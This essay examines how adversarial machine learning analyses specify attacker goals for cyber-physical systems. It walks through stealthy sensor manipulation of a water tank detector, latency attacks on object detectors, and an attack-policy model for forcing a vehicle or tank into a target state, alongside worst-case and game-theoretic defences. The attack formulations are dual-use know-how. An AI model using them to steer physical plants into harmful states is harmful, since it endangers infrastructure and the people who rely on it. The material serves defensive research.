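# Unknown Attacker Goals in Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems

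## How do standard analyses describe an attacker?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The field began largely with spam filters and later expanded to malware detection and image recognition. It now also covers cyber-physical systems, in which computers, sensors and actuators together control a physical process. Water plants, power grids and insulin pumps are examples. A wrong output from a model in such a system can open a valve or keep a pump running, so the harm can be physical.

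Analysts of these attacks nearly always start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, abilities and goal. The goal is the outcome the attacker tries to bring about or the quantity it tries to maximise. An engineer who inspects the plant and asks who can reach which network can learn a good deal about an attacker's possible knowledge and abilities, but much less about its goal.

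### A water tank and its detector

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small research plant in Singapore that can purify five gallons of drinking water a minute. In its first stage, a sensor reports the water level in a tank in millimetres, a motorised valve lets water in, and a pump moves it on, with a second pump on standby. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and sends commands to the valve and pumps. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a few lines of the plant's log, in which the valve is open, the main pump is running, and the level rises from 523.867 to 524.103 to 524.221 in two seconds.

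Jia and colleagues added a learned model to this loop, a recurrent neural network trained on the plant's records to predict its next state from its recent ones. An anomaly detector compares each prediction with the measurement and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) gives the general form of this test. If $y_k$ is the measurement at time $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the model's estimate, the residual is $r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$, and the detector raises an alarm when $|r_k| > \tau$. The engineer sets the threshold $\tau$ to give a tolerable rate of false alarms, which are alarms raised when nobody is attacking.

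Sensors are noisy, so the threshold cannot be zero, which leaves an attacker some room to alter readings undetected. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 524 mm and untampered readings differ from the prediction by up to 4 mm. A threshold of 5 mm avoids false alarms in normal operation, but the detector also misses an attacker who takes over the sensor's messages and adds 4 mm to a reading of 524 mm. A threshold of 2 mm would leave the attacker less than half as much room, but ordinary noise would set off alarms.

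Researchers call an attack stealthy when it keeps the detector below its alarm threshold. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes a trade-off for automated road junctions, where the smallest threshold allows the fewest stealthy attacks but causes many false alarms in a noisy setting. Stealthy attacks are a problem partly because the detector may monitor one quantity while the operator cares about another. In an example from *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), the operator of seven connected tanks measures the level in tank 1 but judges performance by the level in tank 6. The attack stays under the threshold at tank 1, where the detector is, and any harm shows up at tank 6, which has no detector.

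Many plants have more protection than a single threshold. The detector that Jia and colleagues tested uses a cumulative-sum method, which adds up differences over time, so a small bias in one direction builds towards an alarm. SWaT also has 23 rules about how its sensors and actuators must agree. For example, when the level is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. To stay hidden, an attacker must satisfy both the rules and the neural network.

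An attacker may use carefully chosen noise to hide a real manipulation from the detector. Fooling the detector can also be the attacker's only goal, in which case it may add noise to a healthy plant so that alarms go off for no reason and operators lose confidence in them. Jia and colleagues allow for both. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) mentions that false alarms can also be used to set off an automatic response that itself does damage, such as wiping important data.

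### The general attack problem

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade or so, show how to turn a threat model into something one can compute. They describe the attacker by its goal, its knowledge and its capability, and then write the best attack as the solution of an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$a^{*} \in \arg\max_{a \in \Phi} \; \mathcal{A}(a, \hat{\theta})$$

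Here the capability set $\Phi$ contains every manipulation the attacker can make, and $\hat{\theta}$ is what the attacker knows or guesses about the system's training data, input features, learning algorithm, and trained parameters. The function $\mathcal{A}$ represents the attacker's goal by scoring how well each manipulation serves it. The attacker picks the manipulation in $\Phi$ that scores highest on the model it believes it faces. If that belief is wrong, the attack may achieve less than the attacker hoped, or nothing.

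In the tank example, the attacker controls the messages from the level sensor and knows how the controller responds to them. If the score is the volume of water that spills over the brim, the attacker's best option is to report a level that is too low, so the controller keeps filling the tank. If the score is damage to the pump, the best option is to report a level that is too high, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank runs dry. The attacker's knowledge and capability set are the same in both cases, but changing the score $\mathcal{A}$ reverses the direction of the attack.

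The literature has standard terms for different kinds of attack. An evasion attack changes a model's inputs while the model is in use, so that the model gives a wrong output. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Research on industrial control has mostly dealt with evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

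An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, and a targeted attack succeeds only with the particular wrong output the attacker has chosen. For a classifier, which gives each possible class a score, Biggio and Roli write the untargeted goal as the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true class. The targeted attacker instead pushes up its chosen class against all the others. In an experiment they report on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, an attack of this second sort made the system take a laundry detergent for a cup. (Biggio and Roli themselves keep the word "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, and they warn that the two usages are easy to confuse.)

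Standard analyses also classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries and see the answers. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and typically knows the model's architecture but not its trained weights. Researchers disagree about which of these suits a physical plant. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, left white-box attacks out of their survey because they judged them less feasible against real systems. Jia and colleagues assume an insider who knows the neural network completely but can test the plant's rules only by trying data against them.

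### How the goal became a given

Early work described the attacker's goal as a numerical payoff. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. The spammer gains a fixed utility for every spam message that gets through and loses some for every change it makes to a message. In the simplest experiment, the gain was 20 and the loss was 1 per added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The filter uses these values to compute which spam messages the spammer would have changed into the message it received, and adjusts its probabilities accordingly.

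The test collection held 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed only 93. To get this result, Dalvi and colleagues had to assume that each player knows the other's parameters, including the figure of 20. They thought this unlikely in practice but supposed that each side could usually make a rough guess, and they left incomplete information to future work.

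The following year, Lowd and Meek took up part of that work in *Adversarial Learning*. They called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Researchers had begun to vary and investigate the attacker's knowledge, but the attacker's goal was still to avoid detection.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, replaced the price with categories. They used a network intrusion detector as their example and sorted attacks along three axes:

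- *Influence* is whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the finished system.
- *Specificity* runs from an attack on one particular data point to an attack on any point at all.
- *Security violation* separates integrity attacks, which let intrusions through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

Specificity and security violation both describe what the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues come close to describing an attacker without a settled aim when they give the attacker at the indiscriminate end of the specificity axis "a more flexible goal", such as causing any false negative. This attacker will accept any error of a certain kind, but the analyst still knows which kind.

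Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model, and modelled the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses how to corrupt the training data, the test data or both. Specificity and security violation determine which mistakes the attacker wants. In one of the paper's cases, Huang and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, so that it blocked legitimate mail. A spammer might do this so that the annoyed user switches the filter off and sees the advertisements, while an unscrupulous business owner might do it to stop orders from reaching a competitor. Both are availability attacks, and the taxonomy has no category that distinguishes them by motive.

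Deep learning brought a narrower goal. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, in work published in 2018, wrote the training of a robust model as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' : \, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f_w(x'), y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who may move an input $x$ by a distance $D$ of at most $\epsilon$ to make the loss $L$, a measure of the model's error, as large as possible. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who adjusts the model's parameters $w$ to keep that loss small on average. Practitioners call this procedure adversarial training. The attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises, so the attacker's goal needs no separate definition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the expression inside the minimisation as one common definition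 of robustness.

In *Wild Patterns*, the analyst specifies the attacker's goal by stating the security violation, whether the attacker is after particular samples or any sample, and whether it needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps the general scheme. It classifies attacks by type of learning method, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Cisco, whose staff helped write the 2025 edition, says the previous edition grouped attacks on predictive models under three objectives: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Huang and colleagues listed the same three violations in 2011, under slightly shorter names.

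### The same habit in physical systems

Researchers who moved from spam filters and image classifiers to industrial plants rethought most of the threat model. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) observes that an attacker can usually compromise only some of a plant's sensors, cannot read the others, and must finish its calculation within one sampling period. Its false readings must also obey physical laws. For example, if one electric current splits into two, the false reading for the first must equal the sum of the false readings for the other two, or the operator's error checks will reject the data.

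In one standard analysis, the attacker chooses a change $\Delta$ to the true measurements $M$ that maximises $L(f(M + \Delta), Y)$, where $f$ is the model in the control centre, $Y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the loss. The change must be zero for every sensor the attacker does not control, and the altered readings must still satisfy the plant's linear equations. The attacker has no access to $f$, so it trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that. In simulations of a power grid and a water treatment system, the resulting readings got past learned attack detectors.

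In this formulation, only the constraints reflect the engineering of the physical system. The objective is the classifier's loss, as in image recognition, and it has no term for the later effects on the grid or the water system. An attacker who wanted a blackout would therefore solve the same problem as one who wanted a lower electricity bill.

Jia and colleagues are more concrete. They pair examples of manipulations of the SWaT tank with a physical purpose:

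| Manipulation | State of the plant beforehand | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Open the inlet valve | Valve closed | Tank overflow |
| Turn on the standby pump | Main pump already running | Burst pipe |
| Raise the reported level by 1 mm per second | Level between its low and high marks | Tank runs dry, damage to the main pump |

An engineer would want to prevent each of these. But the researchers supplied the intents, which play little part in the scoring. For an ordinary attack, Jia and colleagues infer success when a sensor reading leaves the range that the operators accept, as when the tank level rises above 1,100 mm. For the adversarial attack, they count any error by the detector as a success. The attack cut the accuracy of the detectors at SWaT and at a second testbed, a water distribution network, by more than 50% on average. A missed overflow and a false alarm both lower accuracy, though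 they would suit attackers with quite different goals.

Analyses still assign the attacker a specific goal. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats a vehicle as a machine that moves between states such as parking, lane keeping and stopped, and gives the attacker one target state to force it into. If the target is "stopped", the best policy is to make the camera's model detect a minor obstacle. Users of the accompanying software can change the machine and its probabilities.

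Some schemes barely mention the attacker's goal. Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security*, describe an adversary by its knowledge, resources, access and specificity. Elsewhere they note that attackers of energy systems may seek financial or political gain, but their adversary model includes neither motive.

### The case for fixing a goal

Carlini and colleagues give several good reasons to write down one goal and stick to it. The first is that, without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. "This tank is secure" is such a claim. A single experiment could refute the claim that "no one who controls only the level sensor can bring the water above 1,100 mm without raising an alarm", which names an outcome. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds that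 one counterexample refutes a certified guarantee but not a measured success rate, because the rate already allows for some failures.

Stating the attacker's goal also makes it possible to compute attacks. One standard measure of robustness is the smallest change to an input that makes an attack succeed, averaged over many inputs. This measure can't be calculated until success is defined. In malware detection, for example, Carlini and colleagues note that the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs that look malicious. Once the goal is written as a function of the input, an attacker or a tester can often follow the function's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, to find failures that random trials would almost never hit. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random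 tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

Comparing defences also requires a defined attacker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, held that a system's security is measured against the goals and capabilities it is meant to withstand. *Physical AI* (2026) applies this to robots and vehicles. The success rate of a hidden trigger that forces one chosen behaviour and the drop in performance from a sticker in the camera's view measure different risks, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within the threat model it states. An attack from outside that model may be useful research but does not count as a break.

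A fair comparison requires a properly run evaluation as well as a stated goal. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that many tests use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. They built AttackBench to rank attack implementations under identical conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also rules out claims of robustness to attackers who know the defence and can keep trying when the tester has tried only one fixed manipulation against one fixed defence.

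Work on large language models suggests how unclear goals can hinder research. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial research with these models, argues that their problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate than the older problems involving small changes to images, which makes progress difficult to track. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for the objectives its title describes. This seems right for a research community that wants to know whether its defences are improving.

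These are all reasons to state a goal, but they are much weaker reasons to think that real attackers share it. Carlini and colleagues call the usual restriction to small input changes highly limited as a model of real threats. They defend it because it is well defined and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. They also remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to trick a self-driving car into misreading a road sign, which is a much-repeated example.

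The goal is also harder to choose cautiously than the rest of the threat model. For knowledge, analysts can follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule of assuming that the attacker knows the whole design except for small secrets such as keys. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, because extra knowledge never makes an attacker weaker. Capability works much the same way, since a larger capability set contains the smaller one, and Biggio and Roli advise testers to plot performance as the attacker's strength grows. Goals can be ranked like this only in special cases. For example, a classifier that resists every untargeted attack also resists the targeted ones, because any chosen wrong answer is still a wrong answer. For the tank, however, flooding it, running it dry and filling the control room with false alarms are separate aims, and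 none of them is the strongest. A defender can avoid choosing a goal by limiting its own greatest loss over the whole capability set, but an analyst who has to name one has no equivalent of Kerckhoffs' principle to guide the choice.

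## When does it matter that the attacker's goal is unknown?

A defender can ignore the attacker's goal if the defence keeps losses tolerable against everything the attacker could do, because that includes anything the attacker would do to reach the goal. The proof takes two lines, and most of the difficulty is in its conditions.

### A bound that holds for any goal

Let $L(d,a)$ be the defender's loss when it has chosen defence $d$ and the attacker carries out manipulation $a$ from the capability set $\Phi$. The greatest possible loss under $d$ is

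$$W(d) = \max_{a \in \Phi} L(d,a)$$

Now take an attacker with any goal at all:

1. Whatever the goal, the manipulation $a^{*}$ that the attacker chooses belongs to $\Phi$.
2. Therefore $L(d,a^{*}) \le \max_{a \in \Phi} L(d,a) = W(d)$.

The second line does not depend on the attacker's goal, so the bound also holds for an attacker that misunderstands the plant or acts at random. It also holds for one that changes its mind partway through, as long as each $a$ stands for a whole course of action rather than a single step. The worst-case (or minimax) defence is the $d$ with the smallest $W(d)$. No smaller bound on the loss under $d$ would hold for every goal, because an attacker that wants to maximise the defender's loss will cause a loss of $W(d)$.

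The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, represent a goal as a table $u$ of values between 0 and 1, with one entry for each pair of true class and predicted class. The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta_u$ that earns it the most. If $\Lambda$ is the set of all such tables, they show that adversarial training amounts to solving

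$$\min_{f} \; \max_{u \in \Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y, f(x + \delta_u))\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ counts its errors. In other words, adversarial training already prepares for the worst possible goal. In practice it only estimates the bound, because an exact search for the worst perturbation is intractable for moderate to large networks, as Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*.

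The proof requires $\Phi$ to contain everything the attacker can do and $L$ to count every harm the defender cares about. An analyst can easily violate either condition without noticing. Even when both hold, the defender may be unable to use a defence with a low $W(d)$ because its budget covers only some targets or the defence is too expensive to run every day.

### Goals hidden in the capability set

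The capability set is supposed to describe only what the attacker can do. But Rios Insua and colleagues observe that the constraints in the attacker's optimisation problem often express assumptions such as a wish to avoid detection, which is a goal. An analyst who removes every detectable attack from $\Phi$ is therefore guessing what the attacker wants, and the resulting $W(d)$ holds only if the guess is right.

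Control engineers make this guess routinely, and they have reasons for it. Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026), in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, argue that a defender who notices an attack would quickly shut down the affected communication channels, which would leave the attacker with no payoff. The attacker would also probably lose the access and the knowledge of the system in which it had invested. They therefore study only stealthy attacks. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2026), in *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks*, make the same choice for networks such as water distribution systems, whose states cannot be negative. In slightly simplified form, the worst case they compute is

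$$\sup_{\zeta} \; \|p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y_m\|^2 \le \delta_m^2 \;\text{ for every monitored node } m$$

where $\zeta$ is the false data the attacker injects, $p$ is the network's loss of performance over time, $y_m$ is the output at node $m$, and $\delta_m$ is the alarm threshold there. The constraint on $y_m$ isn't a limit on the attacker's abilities. Nothing stops the attacker from crossing the threshold except its own preference for staying hidden.

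Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018) write in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems (extended preprint)* that fault detectors limit attacks "if the attacker aims at avoiding being identified". They measure security by the set of states into which a stealthy attacker could drive the plant, and by the distance from that set to safety-critical states. Both measures are useful, but neither bounds the harm from an attacker who doesn't mind being detected.

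How much this matters depends on how fast the defender can respond. In the Katz centrality paper, Nguyen and colleagues include a diagram in which the system sets the attack signal to zero after an alarm, and they acknowledge that a detected attack might do more damage at first than a stealthy one. In an invented example, a detector limits any stealthy attacker to a 5 mm error in a tank's level, and an open valve raises the level by 0.5 mm a second. If the operators need ten minutes to reach the valve, an attacker who ignores the alarm can raise the level by 300 mm. The operators' response time limits this attacker, but the stealthy worst case does not include it.

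The problem also arises in image recognition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that many proposed defences assume the attacker must make changes too small to notice. Their counterexample is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. A bound over tiny perturbations doesn't apply to this attacker, who can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

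Putting the missing attacks back into $\Phi$ restores the guarantee, but $W(d)$ can only stay the same or rise, and it may rise so far that it no longer helps anyone choose a defence. For some choices of monitored nodes, even the worst case over stealthy attacks can be infinite if the analyst doesn't limit the attack's energy.

### Harms the loss does not count

A latency attack makes a model slow instead of wrong. A car that recognises a pedestrian correctly but a second late may not have time to brake. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey such attacks on vehicle controllers, battery-powered sensors and other systems. They stress that these attacks may leave the model's prediction unchanged, often by design, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss them.

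The usual target in a camera system is a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, and this step removes the duplicates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, model the time it takes as

$$T = \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}}, & |C| \le N_t \\ c\,|C|^2, & |C| > N_t \end{cases}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate boxes, $N_t$ is a threshold and $c$ is a constant. The attacker perturbs the image so that the detector proposes thousands of phantom objects. Past the threshold, twice as many boxes take four times as long. On one small onboard computer, an attack cut the detector to 13 frames a second, well short of the standard 30, and the defence that Wang and colleagues built brought it back to 43. They also cite an earlier attack, SlowTrack, that raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%.

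If the defender's loss counts only misclassification, then $W(d)$ bounds only misclassification. The defender may still get some protection against other harms by luck. In tests by Wang and colleagues, phantom objects also severely reduced the ordinary detectors' measured accuracy, and an older defence designed to prevent wrong answers kept out many of the phantoms. It worked because wrong answers and delay depend on overlapping parts of the detector. An attacker who wants only delay has a strong reason to look for cases where those parts don't overlap.

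A more complete loss has to describe the plant as well as the model. According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slow model causes a system failure depends on factors like the slack before the deadline, whether delays pile up, and what the system does when an answer arrives late. The same slowdown can be harmless in one vehicle and catastrophic in another. The defender must also put very different harms on one scale, which for a water tank might include a flood, a burnt-out pump and a week of false alarms. Engineers will disagree about the weights, and $W(d)$ depends on them. But defenders can usually judge their own priorities more easily than they can guess an attacker's.

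### Protecting one target out of two

Suppose now that $\Phi$ and $L$ are both complete. The guarantee holds, but a defender with a limited budget may still regret following it. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can afford to monitor only $n_s$ parts of a network while the attacker strikes $n_a$ of them, and they choose the monitored set $\mathcal{M}$ by solving

$$\min_{|\mathcal{M}| = n_s} \; \max_{|\mathcal{A}| = n_a} \; J(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$$

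where $\mathcal{A}$ is here the set of attacked parts and $J$ is the worst impact of a stealthy attack on them. With enough money to monitor everything, there would be nothing to choose.

In this example with invented numbers, a plant has two targets, overpressure and a forced shutdown, and the defender can protect one of them. The defender loses 10 from an attack on overpressure if it is unprotected, 6 from an attack on shutdown if it is unprotected, and 1 from an attack on a protected target.

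| Defender protects against | Attacker wants overpressure | Attacker wants shutdown | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shutdown | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The worst-case defence is to protect against overpressure, which guarantees a loss of at most 6. But suppose the defender has some evidence about the attacker, enough to set a prior, and gives probability $p$ to the attacker who wants a shutdown. The expected losses are then

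$$\text{protect against overpressure:}\quad 1(1-p) + 6p = 1 + 5p$$
$$\text{protect against shutdown:}\quad 10(1-p) + 1p = 10 - 9p$$

Guarding against shutdown has a lower expected loss than the worst-case defence when $10 - 9p < 1 + 5p$, which means $p > 9/14$, or about 64%. If $p$ is 0.9, the expected loss is 1.9 when guarding against shutdown and 5.5 with the worst-case defence.

The guarantee still holds here, since a defender who protects against overpressure loses at most 6 whoever attacks. The unknown goal matters because the best defence depends on the attacker. A defender who knew the goal would always lose 1. If the two attackers are equally likely, not knowing the goal adds 2.5 to the expected loss. The increase is largest in this example, about 3.2, at $p = 9/14$, where the two defences are equally good. If one affordable device protected both targets, knowing the goal would not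 reduce the defender's loss.

The defender could also choose at random. If it protects against overpressure with probability 9/14 and the attacker can't see which choice it has made, the expected loss is 59/14, or about 4.2, whichever target the attacker wants. This is lower than the guaranteed 6, but it's an average. Randomising also suits a guard who can patrol a different building each night better than an operator who must bolt equipment to a pipe. *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (Shukla, An and colleagues, 2021) rejects randomised strategies for long-term investment because the players must repeat the game many times to realise the expected payoffs.

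They instead compute a fixed allocation for power networks, where the attacker tries to cut communication at chosen nodes and the defender pays to protect some of them. When the defender doesn't know how much the attacker can spend, it prepares for the most powerful hypothetical attacker. That works because budgets can be ranked from smaller to larger. The two goals in the example can't be ranked this way, so preparing for one doesn't cover the other.

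### How the target decides the route

Attackers of physical systems often need several steps to reach their target, and the target then affects what they do at each step. In November 2026, Choi, Alfeld and Ma introduced CP-ATK, a software package for computing such attacks, in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*.

They describe the system under attack as a state machine. The car mentioned earlier, for example, can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. In each state $s$, the car runs certain learned models, such as a curb detector while parking, and a decision rule turns the models' outputs into an action $a$, which leads to the next state, $T(s,a)$.

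The attacker knows the whole state machine but has only limited knowledge of the models. In each state it picks an action $a^{\dagger}$ that it would like the car to take and tries to fool the models into producing it. This works with probability $\alpha_{s,a^{\dagger}}$. If it fails, the car does what it would have done anyway, taking action $a$ with probability $P(a \mid s)$. Let $q(s' \mid s)$ be the chance that the car would go from $s$ to $s'$ of its own accord, which is the sum of $P(a \mid s)$ over all the actions that lead there. Writing $\alpha$ for $\alpha_{s,a^{\dagger}}$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under attack is

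$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a^{\dagger}) = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q(s' \mid s), & \text{if } a^{\dagger} \text{ leads to } s' \\ (1-\alpha)\,q(s' \mid s), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The $\alpha$ in the first line is the chance that the attack succeeds, and the factor $1-\alpha$ is the chance that it fails and the car behaves as usual.

This turns the attack into a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Only the reward depends on the attacker's goal. It is 1 in the target state $s^{\dagger}$ and 0 everywhere else. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a reward worth less the later it comes, so the attacker prefers to reach the target early. The formula also counts a reward for every later visit to the target, so it means "as soon as possible" only if the run ends there. Solving the process gives an attack policy,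 which lists the best action to attempt in each state.

The attacker's best action in one state can depend on models that the car runs only in another. To stop a car that is keeping its lane, the attacker might push it towards the decelerating state or the parking state, depending on which makes the last step easier. (In the paper's text, the attacker favours the smaller of two values of $\alpha$, which appears to be a slip, since $\alpha$ is the attacker's chance of success.) The best action also depends on how the car usually responds to obstacles. If it tends to overtake them, a small fake obstacle only makes it change lanes, so the attacker needs something like a fake blockage across several lanes.

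Choi and colleagues present their work as in progress and admit several limits. They fix the chance of success for each state and action, although a real attacker might look at the current camera image before deciding what to try. In their model a failed attack changes nothing, but a failed attack on a real system might cause a third action that neither side intended. An attacker with a hard deadline would need a policy that changes as time runs out. They are still investigating other reward functions, and they leave open how a defender should redesign the state machine.

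A tank model small enough to solve by hand shows what happens when only the attacker's target changes. The numbers are again invented for illustration. The tank's level can be normal, high or low, and the run ends if the tank overflows or runs dry.

| State | Controller's normal action | "Fill" leads to | "Drain" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hold | High | Low |
| High | Drain | Overflow | Normal |
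| Low | Fill | Normal | Dry |

Let every attempt succeed with probability 0.5, and let $\gamma = 0.8$. Suppose that the attacker wants an overflow. Its best policy is to try "fill" in both the normal and the high state. By the transition formula, an attempt in the normal state leads to high half the time and leaves the tank at normal otherwise. An attempt in the high state leads to overflow half the time and back to normal otherwise. Writing $V$ for the attacker's expected discounted reward from each state, with a reward of 1 on overflow,

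$$V_{\text{high}} = 0.8\,(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,V_{\text{normal}})$$
$$V_{\text{normal}} = 0.8\,(0.5\,V_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,V_{\text{normal}})$$

The second equation gives $V_{\text{normal}} = \tfrac{2}{3} V_{\text{high}}$. Substituting this into the first gives $V_{\text{high}} = 6/11$ and $V_{\text{normal}} = 4/11$, or about 0.36. The attack eventually succeeds, taking six steps on average from the normal state.

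The defender now adds a second sensor near the top of the tank, so nobody can trick the controller into filling when the level is high. In the model, this sets $\alpha_{\text{high},\text{fill}}$ to 0. The controller always drains a high tank, so the overflow never happens. $V_{\text{normal}}$ falls from 4/11 to 0, and the defence would look perfect in a test against this attacker.

If the target changes from overflow to dry and everything else stays the same, the best policy is "drain" in both the normal and the low state. The tank never enters the high state on this route, so the new sensor makes no difference. By symmetry, the attacker's value is 4/11, and the tank runs dry after six steps on average.

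The defender could have avoided this by securing the readings that the controller uses in the normal state. Both routes start in that state, and the controller holds the level steady when left alone, so neither attack could have begun. When the routes to different targets share a step, the defender can block them at that step without knowing the target. A defender who has tested against only one target cannot tell a defence at a shared step from a defence at the end of one route, because in this example both reduce the attacker's value to 0.

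### The price of preparing for everything

A defender who could protect everything may still reject the worst-case defence because it is less accurate when nobody attacks. In experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier got 93.1% of unaltered images right, compared with 79.8% for an adversarially trained one. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the adversarially trained one's to 45.5%.

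These figures give a break-even point. If a share $s$ of images comes from the attacker, the ordinary classifier is right more often overall when

$$93.1\,(1-s) > 79.8\,(1-s) + 45.5\,s$$

which holds when $s$ is below about 23%. Few systems face attacks on anything like that share of their inputs. The sum treats all errors as equally bad, however, and in a plant a single successful attack could outweigh thousands of routine mistakes. The break-even share would then be far lower.

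The defence Wang and colleagues built against latency attacks has a similar drawback. Before robust training, one of their detectors scored 73.3 on unaltered images from a standard collection. Three kinds of robust training cut this to between 55.9 and 68.9. The team's own method, which concentrates on the background regions where phantom objects appear most easily, lowered the score least.

In control systems, defenses can have physical side effects. With watermarking, the controller adds a small secret signal to its commands and checks that the sensor readings show the signal's effect. An attacker who replays old readings will fail the check. But the signal also disturbs the plant, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes the resulting loss of control performance as inevitable. Nguyen and colleagues add that watermarking can raise control costs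 and shorten the life of actuators.

The attacker's goal matters again when the defender has to leave some attacks less well covered to save money or preserve accuracy. The defender would like those to be the attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

### Attackers who are not the defender's opposite

The worst-case defence is the right choice in a zero-sum game, where whatever the defender loses the attacker gains. Few real attackers fit this description. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to block spam without blocking legitimate mail. Their goals conflict, but the fraudster gains nothing when the provider mistakenly blocks a birthday greeting.

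In a general-sum game, each side has its own objective. If an attacker with goal $g$ responds to defence $d$ with manipulation $a_g(d)$, the defender's actual loss is $L(d, a_g(d))$. This can't exceed $W(d)$, and the zero-sum model overstates the loss by the difference. In the two-target example, the worst-case defence has $W(d) = 6$, but the defender loses only 1 against an attacker who wants overpressure. The overstatement does harm only when it leads the defender to spend resources on protection against attacks that its real opponent would never choose.

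Brückner and Scheffer modeled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter is chosen first and the senders then respond to it. They tried several loss functions for the senders. In the worst-case version, the senders' loss is the exact negative of the filter's. In another, which uses a logistic loss, senders incur a loss when the filter gives their mail a high spam score. This is also reasonable for legitimate senders, who want their mail delivered too. With the mildest penalty for changing messages, the logistic version predicted about 15 added words and 18 deleted words per spam message, but fewer than two of each per legitimate message.

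The researchers trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail from four collections. They compared pairs of filters at each point in time and counted how often one did significantly better than the other. The logistic version beat the worst-case version 48 times and lost 9 times. Some of this gap may arise because the worst-case version does not meet the conditions for their main solution method. The worst-case version still beat an ordinary support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, 50 times and lost 8 times.

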